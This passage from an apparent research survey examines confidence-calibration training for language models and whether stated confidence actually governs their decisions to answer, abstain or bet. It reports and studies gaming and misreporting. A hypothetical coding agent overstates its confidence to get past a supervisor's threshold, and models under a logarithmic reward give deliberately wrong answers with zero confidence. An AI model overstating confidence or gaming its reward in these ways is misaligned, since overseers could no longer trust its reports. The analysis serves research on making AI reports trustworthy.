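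Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with a logarithmic reward. GRPO pushed forecasts to the highest available number for events more than 50% likely and to the lowest for events less than 50% likely, and leaving out the division fixed the problem. *AlphaBet* (2026) found the same kind of exaggeration in a language model under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Damani and colleagues leave out the division. The analysis covers events whose outcome is the same for every response in the group, so the bias could be different when some of the group's answers are right and others are wrong.

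### Averaging over readers with different thresholds

The RLCR formula also follows from asking how useful the stated confidence would be to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer.

The starting point is a scoring scheme from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.99, a wrong answer scores −99, which matches the stakes for the coding agent that may delete customer records.

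Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, rescale these payoffs and then average them over all thresholds t. After rescaling, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. The rescaling multiplies each payoff by 2(1 − t) and adds 2t − 1, which doesn't change whether answering or abstaining is better at a given threshold. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and a fixed rule uses the answer if q is at least t and abstains otherwise.

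If every threshold is equally likely, the average has two parts:

- For thresholds from 0 to q, the rule uses the answer. Each threshold contributes 2v − 1, for a total of q(2v − 1).
- For thresholds from q to 1, the rule abstains. Each contributes 2t − 1, and integrating gives q − q².

The sum is 2qv − q². Since v is either 0 or 1, v² = v, so the sum equals v − (q − v)², the RLCR reward.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak payment, used with people, is the same reward in another form. A person who reports honestly wins the prize with probability (1 + p²)/2, which is one half plus half of RLCR's p². The random number the experimenter draws serves as the threshold.

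Other ways of averaging give other safe rewards. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages the original payoffs without rescaling them, to produce a measure for evaluating models. A right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). With honest reporting (q = p), the average reward is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises with p. The reward is safe despite the logarithm because the logarithm applies only to wrong answers, whereas the ordinary logarithmic score also heavily penalizes right answers given with low confidence.

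This reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence differently. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% lowers the average reward by 0.077 compared with stating 60%, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Under RLCR, the reduction is 0.04 in both cases. A model that can't calibrate itself perfectly may therefore lean towards underconfidence under this reward but not under RLCR, even though honesty is optimal under both.

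Tan and colleagues prove that every such average is safe, whatever non-negative weight it gives each threshold. They also prove that every safe reward is an average of this kind plus a fixed amount that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. A reward that encourages both accuracy and honesty is therefore equivalent to one based on how well the stated confidence would guide people with different tolerances for error.

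### Whose actions the reward covers

In this derivation, the model always writes an answer and a confidence number, and the rule determines when to abstain. The reward therefore ties the number to how a reader should use it. If the coding agent reports 60% and a supervisor applies the 99% threshold, the supervisor will rightly block the deletion. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that the agent will hold back when it has to decide for itself.

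Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model's own decision. They told the model the threshold, let it answer or abstain, and applied the payoffs for that threshold. An ideal learner would abstain more as the threshold rose, but in their preliminary experiments the model's refusals barely changed. They then had the model state its confidence and used a fixed rule to decide when to abstain. The resulting system abstains at sensible times, but this "behavioural calibration" comes partly from the rule.

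Consequences beyond the scored answer and confidence can also undo the incentive for honesty. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses an expert who cares about the decision their forecast will lead to. Such an expert can gain by misreporting unless the scoring rule compensates for that interest.

Suppose a supervisor lets the coding agent proceed only if it states at least 90% confidence, and training also rewards finished tasks. An agent with a 60% chance of being right loses (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 of its confidence reward by stating 90%. If being allowed to proceed raises its expected task reward by more than 0.09, the agent earns more total reward by overstating its confidence.

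### Joint and separate scoring

Under RLCR, a right answer with stated confidence q earns 2q more reward than a wrong one with the same confidence. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard questions therefore gets little extra reward when it happens to solve one. The theorem still holds, because a model that solves more of these questions can also raise its stated confidence, but it may have to improve its accuracy and raise its confidence before it gets the full benefit.

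Ma and colleagues prove that a related conflict arises when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. The training step that most improves accuracy then points partly against the one that most improves calibration. Making confident responses rarer lowers average confidence, but also removes some right answers. This is compatible with RLCR's theorem, because two goals can share the same best outcome even if the training steps toward them conflict.

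Scoring the answer and the confidence separately avoids these problems. If the answer's reward depends only on correctness, a deliberately wrong answer can't help the model, however much weight the confidence score has. This holds even for the logarithmic score. *ConfTuner* scores only the confidence token, and its guarantee covers only the reported confidence. It proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to its true chance of answering the question correctly.

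Ma and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than it looks, because they prove that average confidence on a question equals average accuracy on it only under a strictly proper scoring rule. Their reward instead uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the success rate across a group of attempts with the correctness of the particular answer.

For example, suppose half of a large group of attempts succeed and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 75% for a right answer and 25% for a wrong one. If the model correctly estimates that a particular answer has a 60% chance of being right, it minimizes the average gap by stating 75%, the more likely target. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. It may still work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

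Separate scoring also has a drawback, because it can fail to reward reasoning that reveals a mistake the model can't fix. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a check would reveal which answers are wrong without helping to correct them. Under RLCR, a model that skips the check states 50% confidence and averages a reward of 0.25. A model that does the check states 100% or 0% and averages 0.5, so the joint reward encourages checking. If the answer and its reasoning are instead rewarded only for correctness, their average reward is 0.5 with or without the check.

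This is the closest that joint scoring comes to rewarding agreement between report and action. Joint scoring encourages the model to produce information that both the report and the action could use, but no term in the reward depends on whether they both use it. Separate scoring doesn't provide even this indirect incentive.

I think the choice between joint scoring and separate credit matters more for the quality of the answers than for whether reports match actions. Joint scoring with a safe weight already removes the incentive to answer wrongly, and neither method checks the report against a later decision. Separate credit doesn't fully isolate the answer from the report, because both rewards update the same network, so training the report could still change how the model answers.

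### Why accuracy does not settle which state produces the number

These theorems cover only the scored pair of answer and confidence. They don't apply to whether the agent deletes the directory, asks a question or accepts a bet, unless the developer treats that choice as the answer and scores it.

There is still reason to expect some connection, because proper scoring rules reward reports for using more information. The agent that always states 60% but carries out only the 60 safe deletions out of 100 must somehow be distinguishing the safe cases. If training scored its confidence on all 100 cases, with "safe" as its answer each time, stating 60% every time would earn an average reward of 0.36 under RLCR. If its reports used whatever distinguishes the safe cases in its decisions, it could state 100% for those and 0% for the rest, and average 0.60. Sufficiently good training would therefore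 bring useful information behind the action into the report, at least in situations like those in training.

When the internal state driving an agent's action is wrong, the reward can favour a confidence report that contradicts it. Suppose an agent deletes directories because an internal state treats deletion as 95% safe, when the true figure is 60%. If it reports 95%, its average reward is 0.36 − 0.35² ≈ 0.24. If it reports 60%, its average reward is 0.36. Training might correct the state itself, which would improve both the report and the decision. It might instead teach the model a correction that applies only when it writes its confidence, and the reward for the report would be the same.

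A confidence number can score well even if it comes from outside the model. On one set of questions, a separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. A model could contain a similar predictor, which estimates its success from the question and answer and affects only its confidence reports. Another model could use a single estimate for both its reports and its decisions. If the two models gave the same answers and confidence numbers in training, they would receive the same reward, but they could still act differently when deciding whether to delete the directory.

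## What confidence training has been shown to change

Confidence training reliably brings a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. Almost every experiment has measured only that, so we can't tell from them whether the model's actions changed as well. A few studies also measured behaviour outside the training target, with mixed results.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

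Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both passages present, and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

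The table compares RLCR with other ways of training the same model. The first three columns of figures are for HotpotQA.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| RLCR with a logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Correctness first, then the report only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
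| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The copy trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37 and stated close to 100% confidence for almost everything. Before either kind of training, the model's ECE was 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the new tasks. Training for correctness alone made calibration worse on the new tasks. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is less impressive than its ECE.

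Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence reports were consistent with each other. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidence in the different possible answers should add up to no more than 100%. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they went above 100%, though by less than the totals of the model trained only for correctness. This is some evidence that the reports behave like probabilities, but the check compared them only with other reports, not with decisions.

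The same paper tested whether a logarithmic score leads models to answer wrongly on purpose, as the theory predicts for answers with less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a small prediction game, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options. It could then predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic score it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. Under the Brier score it kept guessing, and was right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't collapse in this way, so a reward that favors deliberately wrong answers does not always produce them.

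Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Doubt*, also use a logarithmic score to train models to state their confidence alongside answers to factual questions. Training substantially improved calibration, including on tasks outside the training data, and they suggest that a "general confidence awareness" emerged. Their evidence for this is again the match between stated confidence and correctness.

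The RLCR formula also works on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which Wu and colleagues used it to train on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, the RLCR-trained model had a smoothed ECE of 0.177, compared with 0.560 for a copy trained only for correctness. Its AUROC was 0.902 compared with 0.786, and its accuracy was slightly higher (39.5% compared with 36.1%).

The model was then tested, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. It still got only about 6% of them right. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, but it remained badly overconfident.

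The system gave far fewer wrong answers at high confidence thresholds when a fixed rule decided when to abstain. The version trained to make that decision itself abstained too often, even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

### Training only the report

Damani and colleagues also took the model trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its confidence number and the written analysis before it. This version had an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was only 0.53. A model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% for every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.236, and this one scored 0.24. It seems to have learned little beyond its average accuracy.

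Restricting the reward in this way was necessary. When the calibration reward applied to the whole output, with no reward for correctness, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

ConfTuner, which trains the confidence tokens with a Brier penalty, worked better on some models than on others. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested each on that dataset and on four that were not used in training. The table gives ECE before and after training, and the last column averages those four datasets.

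| Model | HotpotQA | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

When asked to state their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of as a percentage, the trained models still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the baselines did. The training had therefore taught them more than which digits to write. These tests did not address the harder question of whether it also carried over to decisions.

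### Separate credit for the answer and the report

Ma and colleagues tested their separate-credit method on mathematics and code. It matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO training and had the best calibration of the methods they compared. But the conflict they describe between training for accuracy and training for calibration seems to have hurt RLCR only slightly. RLCR's loss on HotpotQA was small, and its accuracy on mathematics was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for training on correctness alone.

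Separate credit also makes it possible to train a model to state its confidence before answering. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to first estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly. The target is the model's success rate across a group of attempts at the same question, so it changes as the model improves. Training applies a Brier penalty to the confidence tokens and a correctness reward to the answer tokens.

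Training Qwen2.5-3B this way on mathematics alone reduced its expected calibration error from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. The model states its confidence in about ten tokens, so a system can pass a difficult question to a stronger model before generating a long answer.

When the model states its confidence before answering, it can take that number into account as it works on the answer. The reward gives it no incentive to do so, because the answer earns the same reward whatever the number was. *Confidence Before Answering* also warns against training for accuracy first and confidence afterwards, because the model can then improve its confidence score by refusing or giving evasive answers. In that case, confidence training would change how the model behaves, making it easier to predict without improving its decisions.

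### Confidence from a second model

Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a separate classifier to predict, from the first model's reasoning and answer, whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA, the classifier did almost as well as RLCR. On mathematics, it had the same ECE as RLCR, 0.10, and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

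RLCR did better on unfamiliar tasks than a classifier trained with the Brier score. After HotpotQA training, the difference was mainly in AUROC (0.68 for RLCR and 0.58 for the classifier), while the ECEs were closer (0.21 and 0.24). After training on mathematics, RLCR's advantage was small, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.57 and an ECE of 0.25 compared with 0.27.

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison using the critic, a network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the model to predict its reward. On BeyondAIME the critic had a calibration error of 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA the critic's error was higher, at 0.665 compared with 0.459, although its AUROC was slightly better.

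These outside predictors can match a model's own confidence reports on familiar questions, so good calibration on those questions is weak evidence that the reports are linked to the model's actions.

### Why transfer to new tasks is weak evidence

When a model learns about its confidence on trivia and then reports it well on mathematics, there are simpler explanations for the transfer than a general internal signal.

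Part of the improvement can come from stating lower confidence on every answer. A model that is right 54% of the time and always states 100% has an ECE of 0.46, about the same as the correctness-only model on new tasks. If it always stated 80% instead, its ECE would fall to 0.26, but it would be no better at telling which answers were right. RLCR did more than lower the numbers, since AUROC on new tasks also rose from 0.50 to 0.68. But a model can get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones by using clues available to any reader, such as an obscure question or a hesitant solution.

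Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for RLCR's better transfer:

- **Reasoning about uncertainty.** The model writes an analysis of what might be wrong before it states a number. When they told it to leave this out, ECE on new tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The analysis helps, but most of the improvement over the correctness-only model's 0.46 remains without it.
- **A changing target.** The model gets better at the task during training, so the right confidence keeps changing, and this may force it to learn a more robust method. The report-only version, which started from a model already trained for accuracy, did transfer less well. That fits this explanation, but the earlier training may also have made the model a poor starting point.
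- **Shared representations.** The same model produces the answer and the confidence, so the report can use the internal activity that produced the answer.

Only shared representations would connect the report to the rest of the model's processing, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of those representations. Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers on solutions with and without the written analysis. Small classifiers did better with the analysis, but 7B classifiers did about equally well either way. A capable model could therefore get much of the relevant information from the solution itself.

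Even a report that does use the model's internal activity may draw on a different signal from the one that guides its later decisions.

### Agents that predict their own failure

Most of this work uses questions with a single answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained Qwen2.5-7B as an agent on multi-step tasks in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated how likely it was to eventually complete the task. The reward combined task success with a score for the stated confidence.

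Across four versions of the reward, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare, as average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The agent also became better at telling success from failure. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while a control version trained only to use the right format reached 0.71. Most of the gain came from recognizing which tasks it would fail. It did not become detectably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, except in TextWorld, a set of text-based games, where it improved in the early steps.

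This experiment can't establish that the agent's confidence reports drifted apart from the beliefs that drive its actions, even though it got better at predicting its failures without failing less. The prompt asked for an action at every step and did not offer a way to stop or call for help, so the agent may have had no useful way to act on its lower confidence. The success rate is also a coarse measure, since the agent could have changed what it did without completing more tasks.

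A second experiment, which trained the model on recordings of past attempts, came closer to showing a split between the model's reports and its word choices. Hathidara compared stated confidence with token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are when it chooses its next words. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did. After training, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, while low entropy had 0.40 and 0.43, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model now tended to be more certain of its word choices on steps that led to failure, even though its reports had become more accurate.

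However, this training also rewarded the model for copying the recorded actions, which may have made its word choices more certain whether or not those choices were good. Token entropy measures certainty about words, so it need not reflect a belief about the task. Another shortcut was available to the model in the recordings, since a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached an AUROC of 0.86 in TextWorld, higher than the trained confidence.

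### Behaviour outside the training target

The clearest evidence that a model's confidence reports can improve without changing a related choice comes from Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state a numerical confidence after each answer. Before and after this training, they also gave each model pairs of questions and asked it to pick the one it was more likely to get right, a task the training did not cover.

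Training GPT-4.1-mini to report its confidence improved its numerical reports. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, with almost no change in the accuracy of its answers. But the model got no better at choosing between two questions when it answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. On such pairs from three unfamiliar datasets, its chance of choosing the one it answered correctly changed by 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.03). Training the model on this choice did not improve its numerical confidence reports either.

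Perhaps the model's choices already drew on information that its stated confidence lacked. On GSM8K, the untrained model picked the right question in 75% of such pairs, so training there brought its stated confidence closer to its choices. That can't explain the result on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, where the model picked the right question 47% of the time before training and 44% afterwards, while the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.73.

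Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two tasks as separate routines. GPT-4.1-mini improved at both tasks when trained on them together. Llama's confidence numbers also improved, but it became worse at choosing between questions than after training on the choice alone. I think this is evidence that the two kinds of self-assessment are decoupled, but weaker evidence about action, because nothing depended on which question the model picked.

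Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found that training a model to state its confidence can also change how it reasons. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to state its confidence after its reasoning and answer, using the share of ten sampled answers that were right as the target. The training loss covered only the confidence tokens, but on GSM8K the share of outputs in which the model checked its own work rose from under 1.5% to 20%. The model checked more and wrote more when its confidence was low, and its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%.

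This could happen because the confidence tokens depend on the model's internal activity at earlier words, so training the model to produce them can also change how it processes those words. The content of the labels appears to have mattered. When a control used random confidence labels instead of correct ones, outputs were 49 tokens shorter on average, which removed most of the increase in length, and accuracy was about two points lower.

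The link between low confidence and checking is harder to interpret, because difficult problems could cause both, or the model could state a low number because it has just written a long, hesitant solution. Jang and colleagues found similar calibration when they asked for confidence before the reasoning, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. Training the model to state its confidence first worked less well, and accuracy fell below the untrained model's. Confidence training can therefore change how a model works on a problem, for better or worse, at least in a small model and within the same task.

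An older study measured abstention, which is closer to a decision. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to answer trivia questions so that a second "listener" model would accept their right answers and reject their wrong ones. The training data contained no examples of abstention. The table gives the percentage of questions each model left unanswered, including a model whose training favoured only correctness.

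| Model | Before | LACIE | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.8 | 25.3 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 13.8 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 13.2 | 35.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama3-8B, chat | 2.9 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama3-70B, base | 12.9 | 32.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama3-70B, chat | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Abstention rose in every model, and in Mistral-7B it was concentrated on questions that the original model tended to get wrong. But in the two Llama chat models, training for correctness alone raised abstention slightly more. The reward also makes it harder to distinguish report from action. The model earns the same reward for a wrong answer that the listener rejects as for a right answer that the listener accepts. This encourages it to sound unsure when it is wrong, and saying "I don't know" may simply be the strongest way to do that.

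Damani and colleagues tried the reverse by rewarding a model for abstaining instead of for accurate confidence. A right answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. They then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model and 0.03 for RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the correctness-only model. Learning when to abstain improved the confidence reports a little. The abstention reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so a large improvement in ECE would have been surprising even if abstention and reported confidence used the same signal.

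### The missing experiment

No study described here trains only a model's confidence reports and then checks whether its decisions under explicit stakes change to match. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test suitable for this. Researchers asked four models for their confidence, then gave them the option to abstain. Stated confidence predicted which questions the models later declined, even after accounting for confidence calculated from their log-probabilities. Nobody appears to have run a test like this on the same model before and after confidence training, although such a study may exist.

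The researchers would first record a model's answers and stated confidence on a set of questions. In separate conversations, the model would decide whether to submit each answer under known payoffs, without first stating a number that might influence its choice. The researchers would then train the model only on the confidence tokens and repeat both measurements, keeping the answers fixed so that they could not explain a change in the decisions. A second copy, trained on shuffled confidence labels, would show how much any kind of training changes the decisions.

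Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only when its confidence is above 75%. On one group of questions, the model reports 90% confidence before training but is right only 60% of the time. After training, it reports 60% confidence.

- If it submitted these answers before training and now abstains, its decisions have moved with its reports.
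- If it submitted them before and still does, the report has changed without the decision. This is the result that should worry someone relying on the agent.
- If it already abstained before training, its decisions were using something better than the stated 90%, and training has brought the report into line with them.

The last two cases look the same to anyone who only checks whether decisions changed, which is why the measurements before training matter.

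Researchers could also change the reported confidence and see whether the decision changes. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this with two agents, the second of which was trained to use the first one's confidence. Random numbers misled the second agent, but it stayed accurate when told that the number was unavailable. Giving a single model a false record of its own confidence just before it decides would test whether the written number affects the decision. Even if it had no effect, the report and the decision could still depend on the same internal signal, so researchers would also need the comparison before and after training.

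## Whether models bet, abstain and act in line with the confidence they state

If stated confidence guides a model's decisions, the model should abstain more often when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for this with a method called RiskEval. Each prompt gave the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, a stated number of points lost for a wrong answer, and 0 for abstaining. The model then answered or abstained, and stated its confidence.

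A mismatch in such a test has the same three possible explanations as the coding agent's deletion. The stated confidence may differ from the belief behind the decision, the model may not use its belief when it decides, or it may use that belief but have different priorities from those in the prompt.

### Abstaining when mistakes cost more

Suppose a wrong answer loses L points and the model's confidence is c. Answering then earns an average of

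c − (1 − c)L = c(1 + L) − L,

which is positive only if c is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 10, the threshold is about 91%. GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert-level questions. At that confidence, answering earns 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points on average, so the model should abstain.

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, which raises the threshold from 9% to 99%, but the models' abstention rates barely changed. Their stated confidence also barely changed, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

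The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence met it. The table shows results on HLE for five of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + L, so that results under different penalties can be compared.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score with the threshold enforced |
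|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

On HLE, all ten models did better with the threshold enforced, but abstaining on every question would have scored even higher, at 0. The improvement therefore doesn't establish that the stated confidence was informative. The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are more useful. Averaged over all penalties, enforcing the threshold raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.252 to 0.320, so the model would have made better decisions by following its stated confidence.

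Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's true confidence may match its choice to answer better than its stated confidence does. A model that compares its true confidence with the threshold will answer a question at every penalty only if that confidence is above 99%, and decline at every penalty only if it is below 9%. For this to fully explain why abstention stays flat as the penalty changes, the model's true confidence would almost never fall between 9% and 99%. That seems unlikely to me, but the experiment's design can't rule it out.

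The design also can't rule out that the model has different priorities. The points exist only in the prompt, and a model whose training rewarded guessing may give them little weight. The prompt never states the threshold either, so a model could fail because it didn't work out what the threshold was.

### Giving the model the threshold and the probability

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put the threshold in the prompt so that models didn't have to work it out. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of their training. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points.

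The wording of the prompt mattered far more. At a threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes.

Moon also ran a test in which the prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain at a given threshold. The average result was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A false confidence report can't explain this result if the model relies on the probability it is given. The OLMo 3 models mostly did, while two of the other model families gave their own assessment of the answer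 about as much weight. Most likely, OLMo 3 either doesn't apply the threshold to the probability or gives the score little weight.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more to the supplied probability, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. Although they could apply the rule, they hardly adjusted how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers. With the prompt that offered "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by 3.4 and 2.6 points.

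Some models respond to a stated confidence threshold. As Moon notes, Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they still did worse than if they had always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that Gemma 27B also abstained more at higher thresholds. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

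### The Behavioral Alignment Score

RiskEval's enforced threshold measures how useful stated confidence is at one penalty. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) of Wu and colleagues averages over all thresholds and penalizes wrong answers logarithmically. The highest possible score is 1, and a model that never answers scores 0.

The score for a wrong answer falls quickly near certainty, from −1.40 at 90% confidence to −3.62 at 99% and −5.91 at 99.9%, so a few near-certain mistakes can outweigh many good answers. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that some methods of measuring agents' confidence scored very low for this reason, because they had assigned almost full confidence to attempts that failed.

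ECE can miss this difference. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%), but their BAS scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama stated close to 100% confidence for more of its wrong answers. When Wu and colleagues recalibrated Llama's confidence using a separate set of questions, its BAS rose to 0.02, which is only slightly better than never answering.

BAS makes every decision by applying a fixed rule to the model's stated confidence. Despite its name, the score therefore doesn't measure the model's behaviour, and it can't distinguish between the three explanations of a mismatch.

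### Betting against a stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, had seven models bet on future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first measured how likely each model thought each event was, once from its words and once from its log-probabilities. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet, with limited capital, to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

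Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 40%. A contract that pays 1 if the event happens costs 0.40 and is worth 0.60 to the model. To maximise expected money, the model should bet all its capital on the event. To maximise the expected logarithm of its capital, it should bet (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or a third of it. The size of the best bet depends on attitudes to risk, but even someone who dislikes risk and might bet very little has no reason to bet against the event.

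Each model bet in the direction implied by its measured probability at most 79% of the time, under both utility functions and both measures of confidence. The GPT models bet in the wrong direction more than half the time. Under the logarithmic utility function, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been.

Risk aversion can't explain bets in the wrong direction. The models also seem able to work out a bet, since most of them bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin toss. Random choice is unlikely too, because the directions of a model's bets under the two goals correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90. The remaining explanations include a belief that differs from the measured one and a betting habit that doesn't depend on belief.

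The market's probability could also have changed the model's belief. If the model moved only part of the way from 60% towards 40%, it would still have reason to bet on the event, but if it moved all the way, it would have no reason to prefer either side. The model was told that the market was fair, which might have encouraged it to adopt the market's probability. Asking the model for its probability again after showing it the market's would help to test this.

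### Defending answers under challenge

The same paper tested whether models are more likely to keep confident answers than doubtful ones when challenged. After a model answered a question, the researchers told it the answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed its answer. They measured confidence from log-probabilities or repeated samples of the answer, so this test doesn't involve stated confidence.

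A score of +1 means the model always kept its answers more often as its confidence rose, and −1 means it always kept them less often. The table shows averages over four datasets. The researchers did not use repeated samples for the closed models.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |
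| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The two GPT models did best here, even though they usually bet in the wrong direction, so consistency on one kind of decision doesn't reliably predict consistency on another. The result can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. On SimpleQA, Llama scored −0.89 with log-probabilities and +0.64 with repeated samples.

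A general eagerness to agree with the user can't by itself explain a low score, because the score depends only on which answers a model gives up, not how many. Telling models to hold on to confident beliefs and be flexible about uncertain ones raised Llama's score with repeated samples from 0.59 to 0.75, so some of the problem seems to be that the model did not use the information it had.

### Overconfident captures in hidden-information chess

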